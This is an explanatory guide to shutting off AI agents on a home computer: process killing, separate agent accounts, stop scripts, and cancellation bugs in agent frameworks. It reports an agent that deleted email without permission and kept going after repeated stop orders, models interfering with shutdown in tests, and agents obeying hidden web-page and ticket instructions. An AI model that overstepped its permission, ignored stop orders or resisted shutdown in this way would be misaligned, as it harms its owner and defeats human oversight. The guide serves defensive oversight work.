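# Shutting off AI agents on a personal computer and recovering without them

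## What has to stop, and why the model cannot be trusted to stop itself

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. On a personal computer, it may read files, run commands, send mail and spend money, all in the owner's name. To shut one off, the owner has to end its programs, keep them from restarting, revoke their access and still be able to use the computer afterwards. The owner may have to do this while the AI software itself is broken. Telling the agent to stop is the obvious method, but it may not work, as a case from February 2026 shows.

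Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw on a Mac mini and talked to it from her phone. She asked it to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so, but it started deleting emails. Her screenshots, which Willison (2026) describes, show her asking what is going on at 6:00 PM, then writing "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Between her messages, the agent kept issuing mail commands, one of them with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. Yue then ran to the Mac mini. She later wrote to the agent that she could not get it to stop until she had "killed all the processes on the host" (IBTimes UK, *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*).

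That much comes from Yue's own report, which includes screenshots. The press accounts based on it differ in some details. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* counts two orders to stop, but the screenshots show three. IBTimes UK reports that thousands of messages vanished, a figure that does not appear in the posts Willison reproduced. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) is more careful and records only that the agent reportedly "attempted to delete emails".

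A model works from a context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, including instructions, conversation, and whatever its tools have returned. When the window fills up, the software around the model compresses the older material, a step known as compaction, and details can be lost. Yue believes this is what happened to her instruction to wait. Her real inbox was far larger than the toy inbox on which the same routine had worked for weeks, and she says its size triggered compaction. This is plausible, and she knew the setup, but it is a diagnosis after the fact, and it explains only why the agent started deleting. It doesn't obviously explain why the agent kept going after her three later messages, which were among the newest text in the conversation and so the least likely to have been lost in the same compaction. The software may have held them in a queue until the current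 job ended, or the model may have received them and carried on. The screenshots are consistent with both possibilities, and in either case her order to stop had to go through the agent itself.

### The parts of an agent

The model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot delete an email itself. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, carries out actions like this. It sends the context to the model and reads the reply. If the reply contains a tool call, such as a mail command, the harness executes it, adds the result to the context and sends the context to the model again. A harness may repeat this loop hundreds of times for one request.

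A process is a running program that has its own memory and that the operating system identifies by a number. The harness is at least one process, and the commands it launches are usually others. Killing a process means having the operating system end it, and the process cannot block this. Freezing a process suspends it so that someone can inspect it or let it resume. Every process runs under a user account, which largely determines what files it may open. An agent that runs under the owner's account can generally open whatever the owner can. Running it under an AI account, which is an operating-system account that only the agent uses, limits it to fewer files.

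Many agents run as a service, a background program with no window to close. The service manager (systemd on Linux, launchd on macOS, the Service Control Manager on Windows) starts services and can restart them when they exit, so an agent may start again after its owner kills it.

A grant is any permission the owner has given the agent: access to a folder, a system permission such as screen recording, a key, a logged-in browser session, or a token. A token is a string of characters that a mail provider or other online service accepts in place of a password. The AI stack is everything the agent needs to run, including the model or the connection to it, the harness, services, connectors, settings and stored memory.

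Effects are changes outside the agent's own memory, such as a deleted file or a sent message. Killing the agent's process does not reverse them. It may not prevent new ones either, because a mail server that has already accepted a bulk request can keep processing it. A late effect is one that happens after the owner has been told that the agent stopped.

### Where the agent runs

What the owner gains by killing a process depends on where the model and the harness are. There are three common arrangements.

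The model and the harness may both run on the owner's computer, often as separate processes, with the model in a small local server that answers requests. In that case, the owner has to stop both. Killing the harness ends the loop and prevents further tool calls, provided the kill also reaches the commands the harness launched. But if the owner kills only the harness, the server keeps running, using several gigabytes of memory and still able to answer any other program that has its address. If the owner kills only the server, the harness keeps running and may retry, switch to another model, or finish its current command.

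If instead the harness runs locally and the model runs in the cloud, killing the local processes is about as effective as before. The provider's computers may finish generating a reply, and the owner may pay for it, but nothing on the owner's computer is left to carry it out. Yue's harness ran on the Mac mini, so killing the processes there was enough to stop the deleting, wherever the model was running.

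A local kill achieves least when the agent's harness runs in the cloud and reaches the computer through a connector, a small local program that carries out commands it receives over the network. Killing the connector protects the computer, but the agent keeps running on the provider's machines. If it holds a token for the owner's mailbox, it can keep deleting mail with the computer switched off. The owner has to stop the agent at the provider, from a web page or another device, and also revoke its access at the mail service. When the connector restarts, work waiting in the cloud may resume.

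Pulling the network cable affects the three kinds of agent differently. A fully local agent keeps working on local files. An agent that runs on the computer but uses a cloud model stalls when it next needs a reply from the model, though a command already under way will finish. An agent that runs in the cloud loses access to the computer but keeps its access to everything else.

In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) describes the same difficulty for agentic AI in general. Control is divided among many actors, and a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. He proposes a duty to keep a working stop at each site where such a system can be halted. He also had two language models code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. Of the 1,213 he retained, roughly eighty percent involved no stop at all. Where a stop had been possible but absent in an agentic system,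 what was missing was mostly technical capacity rather than legal authority. The percentage deserves some caution, because reported incidents are a skewed sample and machine coding adds errors. The finding about agents does match Yue's case, in which nobody disputed her right to stop the agent.

### What a shutdown has to deliver

A complete shutdown has four results:

1. Execution ends. This includes the commands that the harness launched, and any part of the agent that runs in the cloud.
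2. Nothing restarts, whether at once, at the next login or at three in the morning because of a scheduled job.
3. Access is withdrawn. A token can outlive the process that used it, and grants that still work after the agent's processes have ended are residual authority, usable by a restarted agent or by anyone who copied them.
4. A human can still use the computer. Someone can log in, open the files and change the settings without the agent's help, if need be through a recovery account, a local administrator account kept for emergencies whose credentials the agent has never been able to read.

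When Yue ran to the Mac mini and killed the agent's processes, she achieved the first result on this list and left the machine usable, but she did not ensure the others. She later discussed with the agent what had gone wrong, so it must have been running again, restarted either by her or by a service manager. It apologised and, according to Tom's Hardware, recorded her request in its memory file as a permanent rule. Killing the processes also would not by itself have cancelled the agent's access to her mail.

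The four results have to hold under three conditions, and these are roughly the conditions under which an owner will want them.

The AI stack may fail, for example when the harness hangs, the model server runs out of memory, or the provider does not respond. Nothing then processes a stop order sent through the chat window, while a command launched earlier may still be running.

The stack may be corrupt, which is worse. It still runs, but a disk fault, a bad update or an intruder has changed the code, settings, instructions or stored memory that the owner put there. A corrupt stack can display "stopped" while it is still running, so the owner can't rely on its reports about itself and has to check from outside, with the operating system's tools.

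The model may also be absent because someone has deleted it, a subscription has lapsed, or the provider has withdrawn it. In June 2026, as Perez recounts, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, three days after Fable 5 had gone public. Global access returned on July 1. An agent's services, scheduled jobs and tokens can remain after its model is gone, so the owner still needs a plan for shutting them down. An owner who had let the agent look after passwords or network settings also has to manage without it.

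### Stops that need the model's cooperation

Ways of stopping an agent differ in what has to work for them to take effect. A chat message saying "stop" works only if the model reads it and then chooses to end the job. A rule in a memory file is better than an instruction in the chat because it survives compaction, but the model still has to read it and choose to follow it. Some commenters advised Yue to have a second OpenClaw watch the first, which makes the stop depend on two models.

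A model-independent stop works without any output, decision or cooperation from an AI model. Killing a process through the operating system is one example. Readers told Yue that a bare "stop" is hard-coded into OpenClaw, which presumably means that the harness catches the word before the model sees it. If they were right, none of her three messages would have matched the command exactly, and someone watching a mailbox empty won't be careful about wording. Such a command needs no cooperation from the model, but it does need a working harness, so it can fail along with the rest of the AI stack. The cancel buttons in agent frameworks have the same weakness.

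*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) measured how often a model stops after reading an instruction to stop. Its benchmark, KILLBENCH, gives web-browsing agents harmful tasks. The 550 prompts cover eight scenarios, including harassment, collecting personal data and scanning a site for weaknesses, and each uses one of ten known tricks for getting past a model's refusals. The second web page the agent visits contains the instruction to stop. A run counts as a success only if the agent stops when it first reads that instruction, before taking any harmful action.

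Some models refuse the errand before they ever reach the page. Those refusals reveal nothing about the stop text, so Lee and colleagues divide them out:

$$\text{conditional halt rate} = \frac{\text{share of runs halted at the text}}{1 - \text{share of runs refused earlier}}$$

If a model refuses 20% of the errands by itself and halts at the text in another 40%, the conditional rate is 0.4/0.8, or 50%.

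They tried four kinds of text: a hand-written command like those attackers hide in web pages, a legal notice citing computer-misuse laws, a string of characters tuned mathematically against a different model, and a text called AutoGuard. AutoGuard came from an automated search for wording that leads a model to conclude that its task is illegitimate. To see whether the texts stopped only harmful work, they also ran 250 ordinary tasks, but only on OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

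| Stop text | Mean conditional halt rate, all agents | Harmful runs halted, GPT-5.2 | Ordinary tasks completed, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78.66% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 49.96% | 22.00% |
| Hand-written command | 46.3% | 52.90% | 0.80% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 31.88% | 1.60% |
| Tuned string | 3.7% | 6.12% | 48.39% |

Results varied widely around the averages. AutoGuard reached 98.11% on Grok-4.3 in a version of the agent that also receives the page as an image. Averaged over all four texts, GPT-5.2 halted 46.2% of the time and Google's Gemma4 8.9%. When the agent's system prompt (the standing instructions that the harness places before the conversation) included an instruction to ignore stop signals in web pages, AutoGuard fell to 16.4% and the hand-written command to 7.7%.

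None of these figures estimates how often OpenClaw would have heeded Yue. They are too high in one respect, because Lee and colleagues made sure that every agent that reached the second page saw the text. They are probably too low in another, because the texts came from a stranger's web page and the agents had been told to do harm. An owner's own message should have more influence on an agent that is merely mistaken. Each figure also comes from a single round of runs, the benchmark covers only web browsing and not agents that run commands on a computer, and GPT-5.2 has since had successors. Still, compliance ranged from almost never to almost always depending on the model and a few lines of standing instructions, and that sensitivity seems likely to apply here too. On a personal computer, those lines may be in a file that a corrupt stack or an intruder can rewrite.

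Lee and colleagues take their idea of a kill switch from industrial machinery, where the means of halting a running process is outside the process. A stop text only partly fits that description, because it is outside the process but works through the model. They still had reason to study it, because their defender is a website operator who has no other way to stop somebody else's agent. The owner of a computer, however, can kill the process on her own machine.

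In tests, models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down, as Semafor noted in July 2026. It is hard to say how often they would do so on a home computer, but the shutdown can be designed without knowing. Asking a model to stop fails if the instruction is lost, the harness hangs or the model resists. A kill from outside the AI stack doesn't depend on the model or the harness to carry it out.

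Asking the agent to stop first can still be useful, because an agent that cooperates can finish writing a file or note how far it got, while killing it may leave a folder half moved. If nothing harmful is under way, a request with a short time limit has little downside. But the owner shouldn't treat the agent's "I have stopped" as proof that it has.

### The AI Kill Switch Act is about a different switch

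The term "kill switch" also appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran aimed at the companies that operate the largest models. The draft text posted by Lieu's office covers a company if it offers others a system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to train, and if it earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. The company would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model from answering, cut off particular accounts or all users, and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order it to use that ability. The bill exempts anyone who operates a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, so it would give a household with an agent on a Mac mini neither new duties nor a new way to shut the agent off.

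The bill is not law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reported on November 26 that the bill, introduced on July 23, was in the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January. On December 4, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) listed a kill-switch requirement among the ideas under discussion and found no clear consensus on which of them could reach final legislation. A Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button", according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. In the same article, Jason Rebholz, co-founder of Evoke Security, considers a universal switch close to impossible today and advises IT teams to manage the agents under their own control.

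If the bill did pass, its main effect on a home computer would be to add another way for the owner to lose access to a model. A federal order could make a cloud model unavailable at short notice, but the harness, services and tokens would remain on the owner's machine. The company would have to notify users of the order "to the extent practicable" and say how it might affect them. The owner would still have to clean up what was left on the computer.

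## Preparing the computer before an agent is installed

Most people install an agent by running its setup program from their own account. The agent then has the owner's permissions, and so do the scripts and command interpreters it launches, as IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* (2026) explains. The agent is also hard to remove, because the operating system keeps no separate record of what belongs to it.

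Suppose the owner wants to remove an agent that runs under her own account. The process list shows several programs called `node` or `python`, names that other software also uses, and all of them run under her name. She could kill every process in her account, but that would log her out and lose her unsaved work. She can't pick out the agent's files by sorting by owner, because her account owns them too. The agent could also have added login items and scheduled jobs, since an ordinary user can do that without an administrator's password. Tokens are a bigger problem, because her browser keeps logged-in sessions in her profile and command-line tools often leave keys in her home folder, and the agent could read many of these. She can't tell which ones it read, so to be safe she has to replace them all.

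### A separate account for the agent

Running the agent in a separate account without administrator rights keeps most of its files and processes apart from the owner's. The operating system labels every process and file with an account, so the owner can list or kill everything the agent runs, search the disk for its files, block its account from logging in and delete it, without affecting her own account. Without administrator rights, the agent also can't install system services or change her password.

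The AI account doesn't protect data that the owner lets the agent reach from inside it. If she signs the account's browser into her main Google account, the agent regains access to her mail and perhaps to her saved passwords. Running OpenClaw in an AI account would not have made Yue's mailbox any safer, because a mail token works the same from any account. It is better to give the agent its own mailbox and forward selected messages to it.

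On Linux, `sudo useradd --create-home --shell /bin/bash aiagent` creates the agent's account. The owner keeps this account out of the `sudo`, `wheel` and `docker` groups. Members of `docker` can start a container with access to the whole disk, which effectively gives them administrator rights. The owner also closes their own home folder to other users with `chmod 700 ~` and makes a shared work folder elsewhere, such as `/srv/agent`. If the agent runs in the background, the owner writes a service file under `/etc/systemd/system` with the line `User=aiagent`. The administrator account, root, owns that file, so the agent can't change how systemd starts it.

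On a Mac, she adds a Standard user under Users & Groups in System Settings. macOS puts its local users in a shared group, `staff`, which can often read files at the top level of a home folder, so `chmod 700 ~` is worth running on a Mac too. She should not sign the new account into her own Apple Account. An agent that clicks and types needs a graphical session, which she can open through fast user switching. For a background agent, the `UserName` key in a launchd file under `/Library/LaunchDaemons` sets which account the agent runs under, like the `User=` line on Linux.

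### Agent accounts in Windows 11

Windows can create such an account automatically, at least for some agents. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced the design together with Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks and types in the owner's apps. The agent runs under a separate standard account (one without administrator rights), which Windows creates only when the owner turns on the agent workspace. This workspace is a second Windows session with its own desktop, where the agent can work while the owner uses hers. She shares files with the agent's account as she would with a family member's, and can withdraw access later.

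According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the feature is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on, which enables it for everyone who uses the computer. An agent in the workspace can request access to six folders in the owner's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. From preview build 26100.7344 on, Windows asks for the owner's consent, and each agent has a settings page where she can choose to always allow access, be asked every time, or never allow it. The agent can also open any folder that all logged-in users can open, and use any app installed for all users.

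So the account makes the agent easier to remove but may do little to protect the owner's documents. Those six folders hold most of the files people would hate to lose, and consent lets the agent write to them as well as read them. "Ask every time" seems the best setting for an agent that only occasionally needs a file.

That page, which Microsoft last revised in December 2025, describes a preview for Windows Insiders, the volunteers who test unfinished versions. Microsoft has since released Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which developers use to restrict what an agent can reach. Microsoft previewed MXC in June 2026 and declared it generally available on October 7. Two of its several kinds of container matter most here. According to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), process isolation keeps the agent in the user's own environment but restricts its access to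 files and network addresses. Session isolation gives the agent its own user account, with a desktop and clipboard separate from the owner's, and Windows attributes the agent's actions to that account.

Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* points out that an agent gets these protections only if its developer has built MXC in. It lists GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex, OpenClaw and LM Studio among the products that support MXC, and Claude Code among those still to come. Support for MXC doesn't guarantee that an agent has a separate account. GitHub's command-line agent uses process isolation, and the coding agent in Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* runs in the user's session, where Windows can tag the agent's processes and tokens to identify them. Tags help the owner work out what happened, but she can't disable a tag as she could an account.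 Session isolation may also need a newer Windows build than she has, since in June Microsoft listed a preview build as the minimum.

She can check which account the agent runs under in the Details tab of Task Manager, where the "User name" column shows the account for each process. If the agent's processes appear under her own name, she can create a standard account by hand, under Accounts in Settings, and install the agent in that account.

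### The recovery account and Administrator Protection

The owner should create the recovery account before she installs the agent, because an agent running in her session may be able to see what she types. It should be a local account, because anyone who can read her email may be able to reset an online account's password, and email is often the first thing an agent gets access to. She should write the password on paper and not store it on the computer. Then she should log in once to confirm that the account has administrator rights and can unlock the disk. On a Mac with disk encryption, `sudo fdesetup list` shows which accounts can unlock it. If she then makes her everyday account a standard one, an agent running in it won't have administrator rights.

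Many people will keep using an administrator account, and Administrator Protection in Windows 11 version 26H2 is useful mainly to them. Normally, a Windows administrator works with reduced rights until she approves a prompt, and then the program runs with full rights under the same account. Malicious software already running in that account has repeatedly bypassed the prompt. With Administrator Protection, she has to confirm with Windows Hello (a PIN, fingerprint or face), and Windows runs the program under a separate hidden administrator account whose rights last only as long as the task.

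Mynavi News reports that the feature is off by default. Companies can enable it through their management tools, but the switch for everyone else, planned for the Windows Security app, was still in Insider testing when 26H2 came out. Households can't rely on it yet. The feature also doesn't protect the owner's documents, since an agent running in her account can delete them without administrator rights.

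### What must work without the AI

The owner must be able to start the computer, unlock the disk, log in, open a command line and change network settings without an AI service. If any of these steps requires one, she can't shut off the agent without losing the means to repair the machine, and she loses those means anyway when the model becomes unavailable.

This rule is easy to break by accident. An agent asked to filter advertisements may route all web traffic through a small program of its own, and when that program stops, every browser loses its connection. An assistant that suggests commands may add a line to the shell's start-up file that waits for a response from a local model, so new terminal windows hang if the model is gone. An agent may also hold the only copy of the router password.

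Convenience can have a similar effect even when the software doesn't depend on the AI. At its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft announced that Copilot would diagnose faults such as a slow network connection, according to Vesti.bg's *Copilot става персонален и умен помощник в Windows* (2026). The feature had not shipped. Once it ships, the ordinary settings pages will presumably remain, but an owner who has never opened them will have to learn them during an emergency.

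To look for violations, the owner can list which services depend on the AI ones. For a local model server called `ollama`, the commands are:

- On Linux, `systemctl list-dependencies --reverse ollama.service` lists everything that pulls the service in. An ordinary boot target such as `multi-user.target` is normal there, because it usually only "wants" the service and the boot carries on if it fails. A network or login service in the list is a warning sign, especially if its own file contains a `Requires=` line that names the AI service.
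- On Windows, `Get-Service ollama -DependentServices` in PowerShell lists the services that can't run without it. This works only if the model server is installed as a Windows service, and many are ordinary programs that start at login.
- macOS has no such list, because launchd starts most jobs on demand and doesn't record dependencies between them. The owner has to read the files in `/Library/LaunchDaemons` and `/Library/LaunchAgents`.

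These lists leave out undeclared dependencies, including the web filter and the start-up file described above. The owner should also check the proxy and DNS settings separately. An address beginning with 127 means that traffic or name lookups go through a program on the computer itself. This can be harmless (127.0.0.53 is standard on many Linux systems), but the owner should know which program it is.

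The more reliable check is to use the computer without the AI for a few minutes. The user disables the AI's services, restarts the computer, unlocks the disk, logs in to her own account and the recovery account, opens a terminal and joins the Wi-Fi network. If any step fails, she should fix the problem before giving the agent real work.

### An inventory on paper

In an emergency, the owner needs to know what to stop and where. This is easiest to find out during installation. She can save a list of services and scheduled jobs before running the installer and another afterwards, then compare them. On Linux, `systemctl list-unit-files` and `systemctl list-timers --all` produce the lists, and on Windows `Get-Service` and `Get-ScheduledTask` do. On a Mac, she can compare the contents of the two launchd folders and the login items in System Settings. The difference is roughly what the installer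 added. Agents add things later too, so it is worth repeating the comparison now and then.

| Kind | What an entry might record | Where it is switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Processes | Harness (`node`) and model server (`ollama`), both under `aiagent` | Task Manager, Activity Monitor or a Linux terminal, from an administrator account |
| Services | `ai-harness.service`, restarts when it exits | The service manager |
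| Schedules | Mail sorting at 3:00 AM; a weekly job at the provider | Task Scheduler, systemd timers, cron or launchd; the provider's web page |
| Accounts | `aiagent` on the computer; the agent's own mailbox | User settings; the mail provider |
| Grants | Mail token made on May 4; access to `/srv/agent`; screen recording | The mail provider's security page; folder permissions; privacy settings |

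The "switched off" column takes the most work and is the easiest to skip. For every online service, it should name the exact page and the login the owner needs to reach it from another device. The inventory should not contain passwords. A printed copy is best because the agent can't edit it and the owner can still read it when the computer is unusable.

MXC can help with the grants on Windows. Clubic describes a learning mode that blocks forbidden operations and records each attempt, and a permissive mode that allows and records them. These reports cover only process containers and are meant for developers, but a technically minded owner could use them to see which files an agent tries to open.

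### The stop script

A stop script is a short file of commands that freezes the agent's processes, disables their restarts and kills them, so that nobody has to remember the commands while the agent is deleting email. The script has to be stored where the agent can't edit it. Otherwise, the agent could replace the contents with a line that prints "stopped". Worse, because the script needs administrator rights, any commands the agent added would run with those rights the next time the owner used it.

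An administrator account must therefore own both the script and its folder, and the AI account must not be able to write to either. Protecting only the file is not enough, because an account that can write to a folder can usually delete and replace the files in it. On Linux, `/usr/local/sbin/stop-ai`, owned by root, is a good choice. On a Mac, a root-owned folder inside `/Library/Application Support` is safer than `/usr/local`, because on older Macs the package manager Homebrew makes an ordinary user the owner of parts of `/usr/local`. On Windows, the script belongs in its own folder under `C:\Program Files`. A new folder directly under `C:\` is often unsafe, because by default any logged-in user can usually change its contents. The desktop is also a bad place for the script, because Desktop is among the six folders the agent may ask to write to.

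The script should also use only tools that come with the operating system, call them by their full paths, and read no settings from folders the agent can change. Microsoft applies the same reasoning to its containers. Its October 2026 announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, states that "an agent cannot be its own security authority," so the policy that restricts an agent stays outside the agent's control.

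### The emergency order

When something goes wrong, the owner works through these steps:

1. Cut the network if the effects are remote, for example in a mailbox or a bank account. Unplugging a cable or switching off Wi-Fi takes a second, and the agent can then send nothing new. If the agent is damaging local files, this step only costs time.
2. Freeze the agent's processes. They can do nothing while she works through the slower steps, and because they haven't exited, the service manager usually has no reason to start new ones.
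3. Disable restarts, covering services, scheduled jobs and the AI account's ability to log in. If she killed the processes first, a service manager could replace them within a second. Some service managers also treat a frozen service as hung and restart it, so this step should follow the freeze quickly.
4. Kill the processes. A frozen process still occupies memory, and anyone with sufficient rights can resume it.
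5. Revoke tokens, keys and logged-in sessions from another device. Her computer is offline by now, and if an intruder has been on it, a new password typed there may be stolen as well.
6. Verify with the operating system's own tools that no process is left under the AI account, and look in the sent mail and other affected places for late effects.
7. Reboot and verify again. Some restart mechanisms act only at startup or at login, so a clean process list before the reboot doesn't rule them out.

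On Windows, the user should choose Restart, since Shut down may save part of the running system to disk and reload it at the next start. Windows may warn that someone else is still using the PC. Microsoft lists this warning as a known effect of an active Copilot Actions conversation, and in an emergency she can go ahead anyway. After the reboot, she should log in to the recovery account first, because logging in to her own account may start something the agent left there. She should check for signs of the agent with the network still off, then again after reconnecting.

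The order assumes that the agent runs on the computer and that the owner is sitting at it. If she is connected remotely, cutting the network also cuts her off, so she should start with the freeze. If the agent runs in the cloud, or someone has copied a token, she should first stop the agent at the provider and revoke its access. Otherwise revocation can wait until after the kill, which takes seconds, because revoking access may take many minutes across several websites. If two people are home, one can revoke access from a phone while the other works at the computer.

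Freezing is worth doing when the owner wants to know what the agent was doing, or isn't sure that anything is wrong, since she can let a frozen agent resume. She should skip it when the computer has run out of memory, because freezing frees none, and instead disable restarts and kill the agent. She should also skip it if she can freeze only some of the processes, since the rest may keep working or launch replacements. If the agent is plainly deleting things and she doesn't plan to examine it, freezing helps only by stopping it for the few seconds it takes to disable restarts, which a stop script can do almost instantly.

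### Who may stop the agent, and who may restart it

Perez uses the stop button on an escalator to show that a stop can fail in two ways. In February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked button until a transit employee did. He died ten days later. Anyone can also press such a button for no reason, and the sudden halt can injure riders.

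A household faces the same trade-off, usually with smaller stakes. Let p be the probability that the agent is really doing harm. Stopping it makes sense when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{missed}}}$$

where the first cost is that of stopping a harmless agent and the second that of failing to stop a harmful one. If a false stop wastes twenty minutes and a missed one means twenty hours of restoring a mailbox, the threshold is about 1.6 percent. The numbers are invented, but for most household jobs the ratio probably looks something like this, and a mild suspicion is then reason enough.

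Anyone in the household should be able to stop the agent without asking permission or knowing what is wrong. Perez recounts how Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, stopped an intrusion in July 2026 without knowing where it came from. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI agents under test. On Linux, a one-line `sudo` rule can let family members run the stop script, and nothing else, with administrator rights. On Windows, it may be simpler to agree that anyone may switch off the router and hold down the computer's power button. The owner can allow this without opening her files to everyone, because stopping an agent doesn't require access to what it has read.

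Some jobs are dangerous to interrupt. Killing an agent halfway through repartitioning a disk could do more harm than letting it finish, and an agent that controls the heating in a cold house may be doing something people need. An owner who wants stopping to stay easy should keep such jobs away from the agent. If she can't, she can mark them in the inventory with instructions for taking over by hand. Freezing an agent instead of killing it also makes a mistaken stop less harmful, though a connection to a website may expire while the agent is frozen.

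Restarting the agent should be harder than stopping it. Stopping it by mistake loses the household some time, but restarting it too early may let it repeat the original damage with the same tokens. Only the owner should be able to restart it, with an administrator password and after she has found out what went wrong. So the service manager should not restart it automatically after an emergency stop, and neither should a family member who wants the shopping list back. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none with a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. His example of Claude Fable 5 is more useful. Anthropic restored it in stages after training a filter that blocked the method used to get around its safeguards.

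## Stopping the processes that are running

Most agents have their own stop controls, such as a cancel button, a pause that waits for the owner's approval, or a time limit on each job. An owner will usually try these before the emergency order because they are already on the screen. They don't depend on the model, but they do depend on the harness, and tests published in 2026 found the same faults in several of the libraries developers use to build harnesses.

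### Pause, cancel and timeout in the harness

An agent framework is a library that supplies the loop, the tool calls and the stop controls, so developers don't have to write them. In *Stop Means Stop*, a single-author preprint from July, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks against what a user would reasonably expect. While the agent waits for approval, no action that needs approval should run. A rejected action should never run, and no action should run twice. Once the program reports that a job was cancelled or timed out, the job should have no further effects.

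Khan ran these tests without a model. Each test is a tiny workflow in which plain functions stand in for the agent's actions and a log records when each action took place. Any failure therefore comes from the framework, and anyone can repeat the test and get the same result.

| Framework | Parallel action happens during an approval pause | Action happens after a cancel | Action happens after a timeout |
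|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | No; it refuses time limits on tools that can't be interrupted |
| CrewAI | Has no approval step before an action | Yes | Past the deadline, but before the error appears |

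LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph, so the five failures in the approval column come from four independent designs.

The approval failure happens because an agent can request several actions in one step, and the framework runs them in parallel. When one branch pauses to ask the user, the others continue. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph, each with one approval request. During the pause, LangGraph ran all 577 actions that were parallel to the request in the same step. It ran none of the 363 actions that came after the request on its own branch, and none of the 331 it had scheduled for a later step. So if an agent asks "Send this message?", the message will probably wait, provided the developer placed the request before the sending action. Other actions may continue in the meantime, and clicking "Reject" won't undo them.

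Approving a request can also make an action happen twice in both versions of LangGraph, because they restart the paused function from its beginning and repeat anything placed before the approval question. The other three frameworks with an approval step record finished work and don't repeat it.

Khan then connected four live models to LangGraph and ran each 300 times. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, the action happened while the approval request was still open: 133 times with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and never with DeepSeek. This 18% rate is not a good estimate of how often the problem would occur in a household, because Khan chose three tasks that had produced it before and built the workflow with the request and the action on parallel branches. Whenever a model asked for the action together with a harmless lookup, the failure occurred, as he expected.

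How often models make such combined requests varies. On customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark Khan didn't write, models put a sensitive action in 71 groups of calls and never paired it with a harmless lookup, but GPT-4o requested two or more sensitive actions together in 9 of its 52 groups. When Khan gave it tasks that called for two, such as deploying a program and notifying people, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Planted instructions also raise the risk. After reading a support ticket with a hidden order to issue a refund, GPT-4o made the dangerous combined request in 95 of 100 runs. GPT-4o is an old model and its successors may behave differently, but the framework would still let the action through.

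### How a cancelled call still takes effect

Cancelling fails for a different reason, which has to do with threads. A thread is a sequence of instructions running inside a process, and one process can have many. Suppose that an agent written in Python is sending an email when the owner presses "Cancel":

1. The harness does most of its work on one thread, the event loop, which switches to another job whenever the current one has to wait.
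2. The mail tool is an ordinary function that occupies its thread until the mail server answers. On the event loop it would hold up everything else, so the framework runs it on a separate worker thread and has the event loop wait for the result.
3. When the owner presses "Cancel", the framework cancels the waiting. The screen now shows that the job has ended.
4. The worker thread keeps running, because Python has no safe general way to stop a thread from outside.
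5. The thread hands the email to the server, and the email goes out after the owner has read "cancelled". The harness discards the server's reply, since no part of it is waiting for one any more.

Khan reproduced this late effect in all five Python frameworks. Tools written to run on the event loop stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where he tested them, because Python can interrupt such a tool at the points where it waits. JavaScript can't interrupt tools this way, so in LangGraph.js even those tools finished their work. An automatic timeout can fail in the same way as a stop the owner clicks. The owner can't tell from the screen which kind of tool her agent is using.

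Khan searched the frameworks' public bug trackers and found thirteen reports of related failures, including a LlamaIndex job that ran to completion after its user had cancelled it. None of the thirteen describes an action running during an approval pause. Such failures may be rare, or the people affected may never have noticed them.

A tool can be written to support cancellation. Temporal, a system for long-running jobs, delivers a cancellation when the tool sends one of its regular signals that it is still running. In Khan's test, a tool that sent these signals stopped when cancelled, while the same tool without them finished its action after the cancellation. Killing the harness from the operating system does not require the tool to support cancellation, because all threads of a process end with it, including the worker thread with the unsent email.

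### Gates on either side of the harness

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a small separate program from which each tool must get permission immediately before it acts. Each request includes the job, the action, and whether the action needs approval. SoundGate refuses permission if the action has already gone through once, if the owner has rejected it, or if she has cancelled the job, even if a worker thread is still running. If the action needs approval, SoundGate holds it until she decides. Otherwise it gives permission. When Khan sent the actions from the same 1,200 live runs through SoundGate, none of them happened during the pause.

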